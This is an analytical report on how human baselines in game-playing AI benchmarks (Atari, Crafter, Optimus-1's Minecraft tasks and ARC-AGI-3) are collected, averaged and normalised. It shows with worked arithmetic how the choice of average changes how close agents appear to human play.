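The results for the plain blocks and the blurred birds differ but don't contradict each other. Tsividis and colleagues left the water, the ice and the igloo recognisable, and they measured only the first game, in which most people score little anyway. Dubey and colleagues hid more and measured how long people took to finish the game. They also found that hiding which things were objects at all slowed people more than hiding what the objects were, so both studies support the view that general knowledge matters most.

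The 20-minute figure for the hardest version may be too low. Many people dropped out before finishing, probably those who struggled most. The researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. The 30-minute limit also cuts off the slowest times. Some players could finish only by memorising the level.

Prior knowledge can also lower a human score. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

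### Does an agent's training count as practice?

The Atari figures are a strong reason to count practice. The agent in Tsividis and colleagues' comparison had played each game for 46, 115 or 920 hours, depending on the stage of training. People passed its 115-hour score within a few minutes in all four games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents an agent that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for the earlier Agent57. At 60 frames a second, Agent57's total is 41 years of nonstop play and the newer agent's is 75 days, which is still far more practice at one game than a newcomer has had.

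Counting training also shows how flexible a player is. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points out that people can take on a new goal in a familiar game with little or no retraining, while the agents of the time could not. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes a proposed test based on this idea, in which an agent should learn a game it has never seen in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without massive simulation.

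The counterargument is that people have had training too, and it goes uncounted. An adult has spent decades learning to see, to expect things to fall and to recognise a key, and there is no sensible way to convert that experience into a number of Atari frames. Tsividis and colleagues themselves call part of their comparison unfair, because the agent had to learn to see from scratch. Dubey and colleagues made the same point with a learning agent on a smaller platform game. The agent needed about 4 million actions, while people needed about 3,000. But when the researchers hid what the objects were, the agent did about as well as before, because it had never had that knowledge.

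Training also matters less to someone who only wants to know what the finished agent can do. A company that needs a program to test its new game levels won't care whether the program learned in an hour or in 41 years, apart from the cost. An agent also trains only once, after which any number of copies can play, while each person has to learn the game.

Whether to count an agent's training depends on the claim. If the claim is that the agent plays as well as regular players, only performance matters, and the agent's training doesn't make the claim false. A claim that it learns as fast as people is about practice, so all of its training on that game has to count. It seems reasonable to leave out general training on both sides, such as a person's childhood and a model's training on general text, as long as nobody claims that the two started equal.

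It is hard to separate a language model's general training from practice at a particular game. Reading the manual for Frostbite raised people's first scores fivefold, so reading about a game can replace some practice. Companies seldom publish their models' training data, which is a good reason to use new or obscure games for claims about learning. For games the agent has trained on, researchers can instead give people more practice, letting them play until their scores stop rising and using the scores from after that point.

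## How attempts are combined into an average

Most papers reduce the players' individual attempts to one number. The Optimus-1 study averaged up to 6,700 human attempts in four steps to get an overall success rate of 36.41%. It averaged each player's attempts at a task into a success rate for that player, the players' rates into a rate for the task, the task rates into a rate for each group of tasks, and the group rates into the overall figure.

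In each round, researchers can take the mean (the sum divided by the number of values), the median (the middle value in order of size) or the best value. Each answers a different question:

| Values combined | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's attempts at a task | How often does this player succeed? | Does this player succeed more often than not? | Has this player ever succeeded? |
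| All players' rates on a task | How often do these players succeed on average? | How well does the middle player do? | How well does the strongest player do? |
| All tasks' rates in a group | How likely is success on a random task from the group? | How likely is success on the middle task? | How likely is success on the easiest task? |
| All groups' rates | How likely is success if every group counts equally? | How likely is success in the middle group? | How likely is success in the easiest group? |

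The best result depends on the number of attempts. A player who succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 99.9% chance in thirty. If people play a task ten times and the agent plays it thirty times, comparing their best results favours the agent even when both are equally good.

An average across tasks needs a rule for handling uneven numbers of attempts. Optimus-1 played some of the six gold tasks about 26 times and others up to 80 times. Li and colleagues averaged the six success rates, which gives 8.51%. Pooling all the attempts instead gives about 10%, because the agent played its two best gold tasks, the pickaxe and the ingot, most often. Averaging the rates is better here because the number of runs per task doesn't reflect how much the task matters.

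With medians and best values, the order of the rounds matters too. Take an invented case of three players who each have a speciality:

| Player | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) | Task 3 (%) | Player's mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 37 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 37 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 90 | 37 |

The median player averages 37% across the tasks. Taking the median score on each task and then averaging gives 10%, while taking the best score on each task gives 90%. An agent that succeeds in 50% of attempts at every task has a higher average than any of the three players, but it falls far short of the 90%, which is what a team would score if it could assign its best player to each task.

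### Five overall figures from one table

The Optimus-1 paper publishes success rates for seven groups of tasks, which is enough to try several ways of computing an overall figure. The calculations below are the writer's own arithmetic, except for the first, which reproduces the published result. That result is the plain mean of the iron, gold, diamond, redstone and armour rates:

- People: (86.00 + 17.31 + 16.98 + 33.27 + 28.48) / 5 = 36.41
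- Optimus-1: (46.69 + 8.51 + 11.61 + 25.02 + 19.47) / 5 = 22.26

The agent therefore reaches 61% of the human rate. But the iron group has 16 tasks and the gold group only six. To give every task equal weight, multiply each group's rate by its number of tasks, add up the results and divide by the 48 tasks in the five groups:

- People: (16 × 86.00 + 6 × 17.31 + 7 × 16.98 + 6 × 33.27 + 13 × 28.48) / 48 = 45.18
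- Optimus-1: (16 × 46.69 + 6 × 8.51 + 7 × 11.61 + 6 × 25.02 + 13 × 19.47) / 48 = 26.72

Both averages rise because iron is the easiest of the five groups and now makes up a third of the total instead of a fifth. The agent's share of the human rate falls slightly, to 59%, because the agent does relatively badly on iron.

Both calculations can also include wood and stone. If all seven groups count equally, the sums are 382.04 for people and 302.25 for the agent, and the averages are 54.58% and 43.18%. If all 67 tasks count equally, the ten wood and nine stone tasks add 1,900 to the human total and 1,817.15 to the agent's, and the averages are 60.73% for people and 46.26% for the agent.

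The last method divides the agent's rate by the human rate in each group, then averages the ratios. The seven ratios, from wood to armour, are 99%, 92%, 54%, 49%, 68%, 75% and 68%, and their mean is 72%.

| Method | People (%) | Optimus-1 (%) | Gap in points | Agent's share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups, equal weight (published) | 36.41 | 22.26 | 14.2 | 61% |
| Five groups, weighted by tasks | 45.18 | 26.72 | 18.5 | 59% |
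| Seven groups, equal weight | 54.58 | 43.18 | 11.4 | 79% |
| All 67 tasks, equal weight | 60.73 | 46.26 | 14.5 | 76% |
| Mean of the seven ratios | | | | 72% |

The same results can put the agent at 79% or 59% of human performance, depending on how attempts are averaged. Most of the difference comes from the wood and stone tasks, where people always succeed and the agent nearly always does. The gap between the human and agent success rates is less affected. It is about 14 percentage points in both the published figure and the average over all 67 tasks, although the agent's rate as a share of the human rate rises from 61% in the first to 76% in the second.

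For a claim about the whole benchmark, 76% is the natural choice because it describes a task picked at random from the 67. A reasonable objection is that all sixteen iron tasks depend on finding iron, so this average counts an agent's weakness at finding iron sixteen times. The 79% average gives the seven groups equal weight, which better suits anyone who thinks of the benchmark as seven kinds of challenge.

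The 61% and 59% figures suit claims about the longer, harder tasks. Leaving out the easy groups is defensible, since almost any decent agent can make a wooden axe and including such tasks hides the differences between agents. But it is then misleading to call the result "overall". The choice between the two figures again depends on whether groups or tasks should count equally.

The mean of the ratios, 72%, suits a claim about how close the agent comes to people in a typical group, but it is heavily influenced by groups in which people seldom succeed. If the volunteers had managed only 10% in gold instead of 17.31%, it would rise from 72% to 77%, while the figure for seven equal groups would rise only from 79% to 81%.

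Readers can't compare the human median across tasks with Optimus-1's, because the human results are available only by group. Optimus-1's median success rate across tasks is about 42%, somewhat below its mean of 46%.

### Crafter and an average that punishes weak spots

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player sees a small part of the map from above and has to find food and water, fight off zombies and make tools. There are 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond, and a game ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game and a human baseline of 100 games played by five experts. The experts received instructions and practised for several hours before the recorded games.

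An achievement's success rate is the share of games in which the player unlocks it at least once. The experts always collected wood and stone, but they found a diamond in only 12% of games and ate a plant they had grown in 8%. In five of the 100 games they unlocked everything. The plain mean of the 22 rates is about 63%, but Hafner's official score uses a different average:

score = exp(mean of ln(1 + s)) − 1

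Here s is the success rate of one achievement in percent. In words, add 1 to each rate, take the natural logarithm, average the 22 logarithms, reverse the logarithm and subtract the 1 again. This is a geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of their product. (The added 1 prevents a single rate of zero from making the whole score zero.)

A geometric mean is lower than the plain mean whenever the rates are uneven. With two achievements, rates of 50% each give a score of 50. Rates of 90% and 10% have the same plain mean but score 31, and rates of 100% and 0% score 9. Hafner chose this average because going from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of games is more interesting progress than going from collecting wood in 90% of games to 95%. The formula gives the diamond improvement about 13 times as much weight.

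The formula gives about 52% for the experts' 22 rates, which range from 8% to 100%. That is 11 points below the plain mean. The published human score is slightly lower, at 50.5%. Researchers usually train an agent several times with different random numbers, score each run and average the scores. To treat people the same way, Hafner randomly split the 100 games into five groups of 20 and averaged the groups' scores.

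Small groups lower the result because chance makes their rates more uneven. The experts ate a home-grown plant in eight of the 100 games, an average of 1.6 per group of 20. A random group has roughly a one in six chance of containing none of those eight games. If the other rates stay the same, a drop from 8% to zero on this achievement lowers a group's score by five points, while a rise from 8% to 16% adds less than two. Because gains in lucky groups don't offset losses in unlucky ones, the average score across groups of equal size can match the pooled score but never exceed it. Random groups of 20 should lower the score here by about one or two points.

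The human score therefore slightly underestimates what the five experts achieve over many games. Splitting their games still makes sense if each agent's score also comes from a small number of games, but an agent usually plays many more than 20 games per run. The 1.5-point difference matters only when the human and agent scores are close.

### Agents ahead by one average and behind by the other

The other common measure in Crafter is the return, the total reward in a game. A player gains one point for each achievement and loses or regains a tenth of a point with each point of health, so the return is close to a plain average. Researchers often express it as a percentage of the maximum of 22. The published human return is 14.3, or 65.0%.

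The 65.0% figure doesn't quite fit the success rates. The 22 rates add up to 13.9 achievements per game, and under Hafner's rules the health points can lower the total by up to 0.9 but can't raise it. The experts' average return should therefore be between 13.0 and 13.9, or 59% to 63% of the maximum of 22. For agents, Hafner calculated the return only from games near the end of training, so he may have used only some of the human games too. Later papers have copied the 65.0%.

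Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, were the first to report an agent that beat the human return after a million steps of training. Its return was 67.4%, but its score was 27.9%, little more than half the human score. They published both measures and explained the difference, although their abstract mentions only the return when it says the agent exceeds human performance. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, later raised both figures, while the score remained below the human one. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, allowed ten million steps, and their agent EMERALD was the first to pass the human score within that limit.

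| Player | Training steps | Return (% of maximum) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 65.0 | 50.5 |
| Agent of Dedieu and colleagues | 1 million | 67.4 | 27.9 |
| Agent of Kim and colleagues | 1 million | 72.5 | 35.6 |
| DreamerV3, smaller version | 10 million | 63.6 | 34.9 |
| DreamerV3, larger version | 10 million | 70.0 | 39.6 |
| EMERALD | 10 million | 76.4 | 58.1 |

The larger DreamerV3 shows most clearly why the two measures give conflicting results. It unlocks the common achievements more reliably than the experts do, and its plain mean over the 22 success rates is 74%, but it never made an iron tool or found a diamond. The smaller version appears to be just behind the experts on return, but if their success rates are right, they must have averaged less than its 14.0 points over their 100 games.

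The agents trained for a million steps also score low partly because Hafner's rules calculate the score over all of an agent's games since training began, including those in which it hardly knows how to move. Kim and colleagues report the return over only the last 50,000 steps, but the score over the whole million. The human experts' hours of practice count towards neither their return nor their score. An agent that plays as well as the experts by the end of training would therefore still have a lower score than they do. The rule suits a benchmark for fast learning, but it makes the human score a poor standard for judging how well the trained agent plays.

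EMERALD's rates come from 256 games after training, so its comparison with people is fairer in this respect. These are some of the individual results:

| Achievement | Human experts (%) | EMERALD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 100 | 99.2 |
| Make a wooden sword | 45 | 98.8 |
| Collect a sapling | 67 | 99.9 |
| Plant a sapling | 24 | 99.9 |
| Place a furnace | 32 | 96.2 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 26 | 41.5 |
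| Collect a diamond | 12 | 0.5 |
| Eat a home-grown plant | 8 | 0.1 |

EMERALD scores higher than the human experts, although the experts are far better at the two hardest achievements. The experts lose much of their score on easy ones. A wooden sword needs only wood and a table, just like the pickaxe they made in every game, so they could have made one more often. They had a sapling in 67% of games but planted one in only 24%. Presumably they saw little use for a wooden sword or a plant that takes a long time to ripen, and nobody had told them that skipping either would lower their score.

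If the experts had made the sword in every game and planted a sapling whenever they had one, with other rates unchanged, their score over the pooled games would have risen from 52% to 56.5%, close to EMERALD's 58.1%. A geometric mean makes a human baseline sensitive to achievements that players don't bother with. Researchers who use a geometric mean should tell players that every achievement on the list counts, since the agent learns this from its rewards.

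With much more training, agents far exceed the experts by either measure, so they no longer need a favourable average. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, trained agents for ten billion steps on Craftax-Classic, a faster and nearly identical version of the game. These agents read the game's state directly and scored 97.3%. A model that sees only the picture and learned from recordings of such agents scored 97.7%, with a return of 95.5%.

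Diamonds remain hard for some agents. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) was also trained for ten billion steps. It unlocks almost everything else in each game but finds a diamond in only 35.0% of games, which is still nearly three times the human rate.

Language models that play Crafter are usually scored with a different measure. *AutoMem* (2026), which trains a model to manage its own notes, follows an existing benchmark and reports the plain share of the 22 achievements unlocked per game. The comparable human figure is 63%. A model that unlocked 55% of the achievements would look better than the experts if compared with their official score of 50.5%, even though it unlocked fewer achievements per game.

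### When no player resembles the average

All these averages can hide large differences between players. The ten volunteers in the Optimus-1 study succeeded in 17.31% of their attempts at gold tasks. Perhaps they were all about equally good, or perhaps two of them knew how to find gold and the other eight never managed it. The published rate fits both:

| | All ten are alike | Only two can do it |
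|---|---|---|
| Individual success rates | about 17% each | about 87% for two, 0% for eight |
| Mean | 17% | 17% |
| Median | 17% | 0% |
| Best player | 17% | 87% |
| Volunteers behind Optimus-1 (8.51%) | none | eight |

If every volunteer succeeds about one time in six, gold is hard for everybody and the agent is worse than all of them. Luck with the terrain probably matters a lot in that case. If the 17% human rate comes mostly from two volunteers who know what to do and nearly always succeed, the agent is better than most volunteers but much worse than those two. The task then depends on something a player can know, and a short written guide might raise the human rate to over 80%.

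A standard deviation between players would show that something is wrong with the average, but a list of the players' rates is clearer and, for ten people, hardly longer. Releasing every attempt is better still, with an anonymous player number, the task, the seed, the position in the session, the result and the time taken. The file for Optimus-1 would have at most 6,700 lines. Readers could use it to weight the tasks as they liked, compare medians, and find out why several of the published human rates don't fit the stated number of attempts.

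Hafner released the recordings of the experts' games, so other researchers can recalculate the success rates or try another formula. The published score does not show how much the experts differed, because each of the five groups used to calculate it is a random mixture of their games. The five games with all 22 achievements might come from five different people or from one outstanding player. Separate scores for each expert would have shown these differences without any additional games, since each expert played 20 on average.

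Most papers publish much less. In *HumanVQA*'s audit of image benchmarks, 47 of the 49 human baselines come with a numerical score. With only a score, readers can't redo the average or check whether any player scored close to it. Researchers should ask for permission to release individual results when they recruit the players, since it is hard to contact everyone again later. In a small study among colleagues, they should also leave out details such as age and job title, because a reader who knows the team could easily use them to identify the players.

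## Scores stated as a percentage of human play

Success rates all run from 0% to 100%, so researchers can average them over tasks. Points in video games have no common scale. In Atari's Pong the winner is the first to reach 21, while in Video Pinball even random play brings about 16,000 points. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the usual software for running agents on Atari games, therefore recommends rescaling each game's score before comparing or averaging. The version that became standard is the human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and the human baseline at 100%:

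human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Random play averages −20.7 and the usual human baseline is 14.6. An agent that breaks even with its opponent scores 0, which comes to 100 × 20.7 / 35.3 = 59%. If the formula left out random play, the same agent would get 0%, although it plays far better than chance. (*ARC-AGI-3* also measures agents against people, but by the number of actions they need.)

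Random play alone would be a poor baseline. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, random play scores almost nothing, so dividing by its score turned ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. A human baseline avoids this problem, but *The Arcade Learning Environment* already warned that people often play without trying to get the highest score, and that they have knowledge an agent lacks.

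### One tester and two hours of practice

The usual human baseline for Atari comes from a single professional games tester. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, February 2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the tester with their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score.

The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes, or attempts, of at most five minutes each. The average score became the baseline. A Boxing match ends after two minutes, so descriptions of five minutes as the minimum can't be right for every game. The tester played without sound because the agent had no sound either.

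Mnih and colleagues called DQN human-level in any game where it reached 75% of the tester's level, which it did in 29 of the 49 games. In six of those 29, it scored less than the tester. Some tolerance is reasonable because an average over one person's 20 episodes is uncertain, but the true average could just as well be higher than the measured one. Later papers generally require 100%.

The tester's scores in later papers don't always match the ones from 2015. In Boxing, the original table gives 4.3 points for the tester, 0.1 for random play and 71.8 for DQN, which puts DQN at 1,707%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) cites the same study for a tester's score of 12.1, a figure many other papers also use. With 12.1, DQN would be at 598%.

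Researchers also disagree about what kind of player the tester was. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the baseline score as an average human's, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls it a human expert's. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde call it a beginner's.

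### The same 100% in different games

Each of these descriptions fits some of the games. The tester got 68% of the way from random play to the world record in Private Eye, 3% in Breakout and 0.002% in Video Pinball. Breakout and Video Pinball show how a low tester score affects an agent's percentage. The random, tester and record scores below come from Toromanoff and colleagues, and the percentages were calculated for this report. The agent's score comes from *Agent57* (2020) for Video Pinball and from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which presents DreamerV3, for Breakout.

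| | Video Pinball | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 15,721 | 1.5 |
| Tester | 17,668 | 30.5 |
| World record | 89,218,328 | 864 |
| Agent | 992,341 | 384 |
| Agent, with the tester as 100% | 50,162% | 1,319% |
| Agent, with the record as 100% | 1.1% | 44% |

In Video Pinball, the ball scores points off the bumpers whatever the player does, and the tester beat random play by only 1,947 points. Every 1,947 points therefore adds 100 percentage points to an agent's result. An agent with twice the tester's points would get 1,007% in Video Pinball but only 203% in Alien, where random play scores very little.

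Because the gap between the human and random scores is so narrow, the percentage is also very sensitive to the random score. The 2015 study measured random play at 16,257, only 3% above the figure in the table. Using that number would raise Agent57's score from about 50,000% to 69,000%.

In Breakout, the percentage is misleading because the human tester scored poorly, not because of the random-play score. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and clearing one screen earns more than 400 points. The tester averaged 30, so most of the wall was still standing when they lost the last ball. A skilled player scores many times more. DreamerV3's 1,319% is correct relative to this tester, but it doesn't mean the agent is thirteen times as good as a skilled player, who might well beat it.

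### A mean carried by one game

A mean over games gives most of the weight to games like Video Pinball. With the tester as 100%, Toromanoff and colleagues' median world record of 4,400% comes with a mean of 99,300%. Their table has a random score, a tester's score and a record for 54 games, which is enough to reproduce both figures and to see where the mean comes from. The Video Pinball record alone is worth almost 4.6 million percent. Here are four averages of the records, with that game and without it:

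| Average of the world records | All 54 games | Without Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99,300% | 14,700% |
| Median | 4,400% | 4,300% |
| Interquartile mean | 6,400% | 6,000% |
| Mean capped at 100% | 100% | 100% |

Video Pinball, one game out of 54, accounts for 85% of the mean. The median hardly changes. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so it excludes Video Pinball in any case. The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100%. It is exactly 100% here because every record beats the tester, and it would be the same for somebody only slightly better than the tester at every game.

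A single game can also distort an agent's mean score. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two agents, one of them DreamerV2, scored above 5,000% in the game James Bond. With that score, an agent that learned nothing in the other 54 games of a 55-game set would still average more than 90%, close to the human level of 100%.

An agent could score zero in almost half of the games without lowering its median score. The median is also unreliable when researchers train an agent only a few times. Agarwal and colleagues trained five kinds of agent 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from the results to see what a typical paper would have reported, since papers at the time usually had three to five training runs. The medians from such samples varied so much that they could put the worse of two agents ahead. Even when one agent was 25% better by construction, showing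 the difference reliably took about 25 runs.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean because it needs far fewer runs than the median and still resists outliers. The paper applies it to runs rather than games, so for an agent trained five times on 26 games, it averages the middle half of the 130 results. But this drops the lowest quarter, where the agent fails, and a claim to play Atari games at human level is partly a claim about those failures. To measure them, the paper suggests the optimality gap, the average amount by which an agent falls short of 100%. This equals 100% minus the mean of the scores after each is capped at 100%. Both measures are useful because some of the newer agents tested scored higher on average but did worse in the games where they were still below human level.

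### World records in place of the tester

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed measuring agents against the best human play instead. They took world records from the website Twin Galaxies for 58 of 61 games and used them in the formula in place of the tester's scores. A few of the records are estimates, because the site listed a distance or a playing time instead of points. Rainbow, the leading agent of 2019, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800% with the tester as 100%. With the records as 100%, the same published scores gave a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games.

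They also retrained the agent under stricter rules. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action, so that memorising a sequence of moves no longer worked, and the agent wasn't told when it had lost a life. The median score fell to 2.6%, and the agent beat one record.

The other change concerned the length of an episode. Most researchers stopped the game after 30 minutes and some after five, while record holders had played for hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on when the researchers stop it, and 30 minutes bring about six times as many points as five. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, apart from a safety stop at 100 hours, and ended an episode only if the agent went five minutes without a reward. These are the results for the retrained Rainbow, with the records as 100%:

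| Longest episode | Median | Mean | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Longer episodes helped Rainbow beat more records but barely changed the median, so the short episodes don't explain why it was so far behind in most games. The extra records are also weak evidence of skill, because in Atlantis and Defender the agent was still collecting points after 100 hours, longer than any person can play without sleep. Its result there counted as 200% in the mean.

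Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman play on Atari were misleading. This is fair if "superhuman" means better than the best people. But a record is the best of very many tries by very many players, while the agent's score is an average of 100 episodes. Suppose a champion averages 10,000 points, with a standard deviation of 2,000, in a game where random play scores nothing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the champion's best result in 10,000 games will be about 17,700. An agent that played exactly like the champion would average 10,000, or 56% of that record.

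A fairer test of superhuman play would have several top players each play 20 or 30 ordinary games, then compare their average scores with the agent's. No published comparison appears to have done this for the whole Atari set. The alternative is to compare the human record with the agent's best score after a similar number of tries.

Some games limit how high a record can go. The record in Asterix is 1,000,000, and the software that runs the game subtracts a million points when a score reaches that number. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), an agent averages 999,999 in Asterix, and the paper's table lists this as a failure to beat the record.

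### Later agents against the records

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set. Against the records it does less well, but much better than Rainbow. *Learnable Behavior Control* counts the games in which an agent's average exceeds the record:

| Agent | Frames of training | Records beaten, of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 100 billion | 18 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 16 |
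| Agent of *Learnable Behavior Control* | 1 billion | 24 |

The number of games in which an agent beats the record can change from one set of training runs to another. MEME, the faster-learning agent from *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, beat the record in 16 games. One was Bank Heist, where it averaged 87,793 points against a record of 82,058, but with a spread of ±104,612. Some of its training runs must have ended far below the record, and a new set of runs could easily reduce the count to 15.

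The choice of mark can even change which of two agents is better. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper on DreamerV2, averages the same scores over 55 games in four ways:

| Agent | Median, tester = 100% | Mean, tester = 100% | Mean, record = 100% | Capped mean, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 215% | 1,133% | 44% | 28% |
| Rainbow | 147% | 912% | 17% | 17% |
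| IQN | 129% | 885% | 21% | 21% |
| DQN | 65% | 284% | 12% | 12% |

Rainbow scores higher than IQN relative to the tester but lower relative to the record. According to the paper's text, IQN leads Rainbow in three of the four columns, but the table shows it ahead in only two. DreamerV2 leads in every column, though capping lowers its mean from 44% of the record to 28% because its scores on a few games are far above the record. DreamerV3 has higher means, at 3,381% of the tester's score and 74% of the record, and capping likewise lowers the latter to 38%.

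The DreamerV2 paper recommends the capped record mean because no single game can contribute more than its share. This mean is a good measure of how much agents can still improve, but not of human-level play, since the tester's own mean on the record scale is 13% and very few people could reach even 50% across 55 games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) also recalculate older agents' results on record scales, the first with a cap and the second without.

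### The tester's scores in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers still use the tester's scores as the human baseline. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (October 2026) uses the scores as they appear in *Agent57* and describes any agent above 100% as superhuman. This does little harm when comparing two agents, because both are measured against the same baseline and results going back to 2015 stay comparable. The word "superhuman" is harder to defend, since an agent reaches 101% in Breakout with about 31 points.

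The tester never played some of the games that researchers now use. *ANO* (2026) fills three of these gaps with suspiciously round human scores from an earlier paper: 3,000 for Elevator Action, 4,000 for Carnival and 3,000 for Air Raid. *ANO* lists random play in Elevator Action at 0. Toromanoff and colleagues measured it at 4,387, although with much longer episodes, and that score would be 146% of human level on *ANO*'s scale. The world record in Carnival is more than 2.5 million.

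Modified games raise a similar problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* tests agents on modified versions of Atari games, but uses the human tester's score on the original game as the baseline for every version. The paper assumes that the changes make little difference to human players, and acknowledges that the correct method would be to test people on the modified games.

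Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested people on changed versions of 15 games. The changes, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, should make the games easier or leave them about as hard. The team recruited 128 players through Prolific (134 in another passage of the paper) and deliberately avoided professionals. Each player practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the changed version for 15. The players' scores rose in 13 of the games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents, which had trained only on the originals, mostly got worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

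An agent can therefore score far above 100% in a game and fail at an easier version that an ordinary player handles after half an hour. Some of the players' improvement may come from practice, since everyone played the changed version last. But practice can't explain the agents' losses, and the percentage from the original game doesn't predict them.

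## Which player sets the mark in ARC-AGI-3

In Atari, one professional tester defines 100% for every game. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the mark on each level comes from one of about ten members of the public who played that game. The mark is a number of actions, not points.

The benchmark has 135 puzzle games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a yearly competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels, the first of which is an easy tutorial. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable objects such as flowers, so that knowledge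 from elsewhere would help as little as possible. The private games are considerably harder than the public ones for both people and agents.

### The study in San Francisco

More than 1,200 people played three early versions of the games online in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that their results could not be used to set the mark because some of them may have played anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded game might not have been their first. The foundation therefore invited people to a test centre in San Francisco, where it could be sure they were playing for the first time.

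Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for coming and another $5 for each game in which they completed every level. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level as often as they liked. After 20 minutes on a game, staff prompted them to finish, and after 30 minutes the attempt ended. About ten people tried each game.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in the same month, reports 458. The difference is too small to matter for the results and may come from excluded sessions or later participants.

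Participants played about nine games per session, but the paper records only 2,893 attempts, or six per person. An attempt had to include more than 30 actions, so the figures presumably leave out people who quickly gave up on a game. The researchers also excluded sessions in which somebody rushed through the games, abandoning the harder ones to try more of the easy ones. The paper attributes this behaviour to a misunderstanding of the pay, but these participants seem to have understood it correctly, since somebody who expects a hard game to take another 15 minutes, and a new one to take eight, earns more by moving on.

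Both exclusions raise the share of attempts that succeed. They affect the mark less, because the number of actions that sets it comes only from people who completed the level.

### From actions to a score

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with the human mark:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the mark is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. According to the paper, the ratio of the mark to the agent's action count is squared because otherwise an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit.

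The levels of a game then count in proportion to their number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human mark (actions) | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 115% (225% without the cap) | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5 |

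The game score is (100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 115 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 100) / 15, or 78%. An agent that stopped after level 4 could score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it played. The overall result is the plain mean of the game scores.

The paper gives two different limits for a level's score, and the difference affects level 3. The text sets the maximum at 115%, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level could score 1.15², or 132%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation matches the text, with a maximum of 1.15 per level. With the paper's formula, the invented game would score 82% instead of 78%.

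The cap determines how much an agent's efficiency on some levels can make up for inefficiency on others. Suppose an agent needs far fewer actions than people on the first four levels of this game. Under the documentation's rule, it can use up to 20% more actions than the human mark on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula, it can use up to 68% more. Under either rule, an agent can score 100% without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize describes a 100% score as meaning that the agent matched them on every level.

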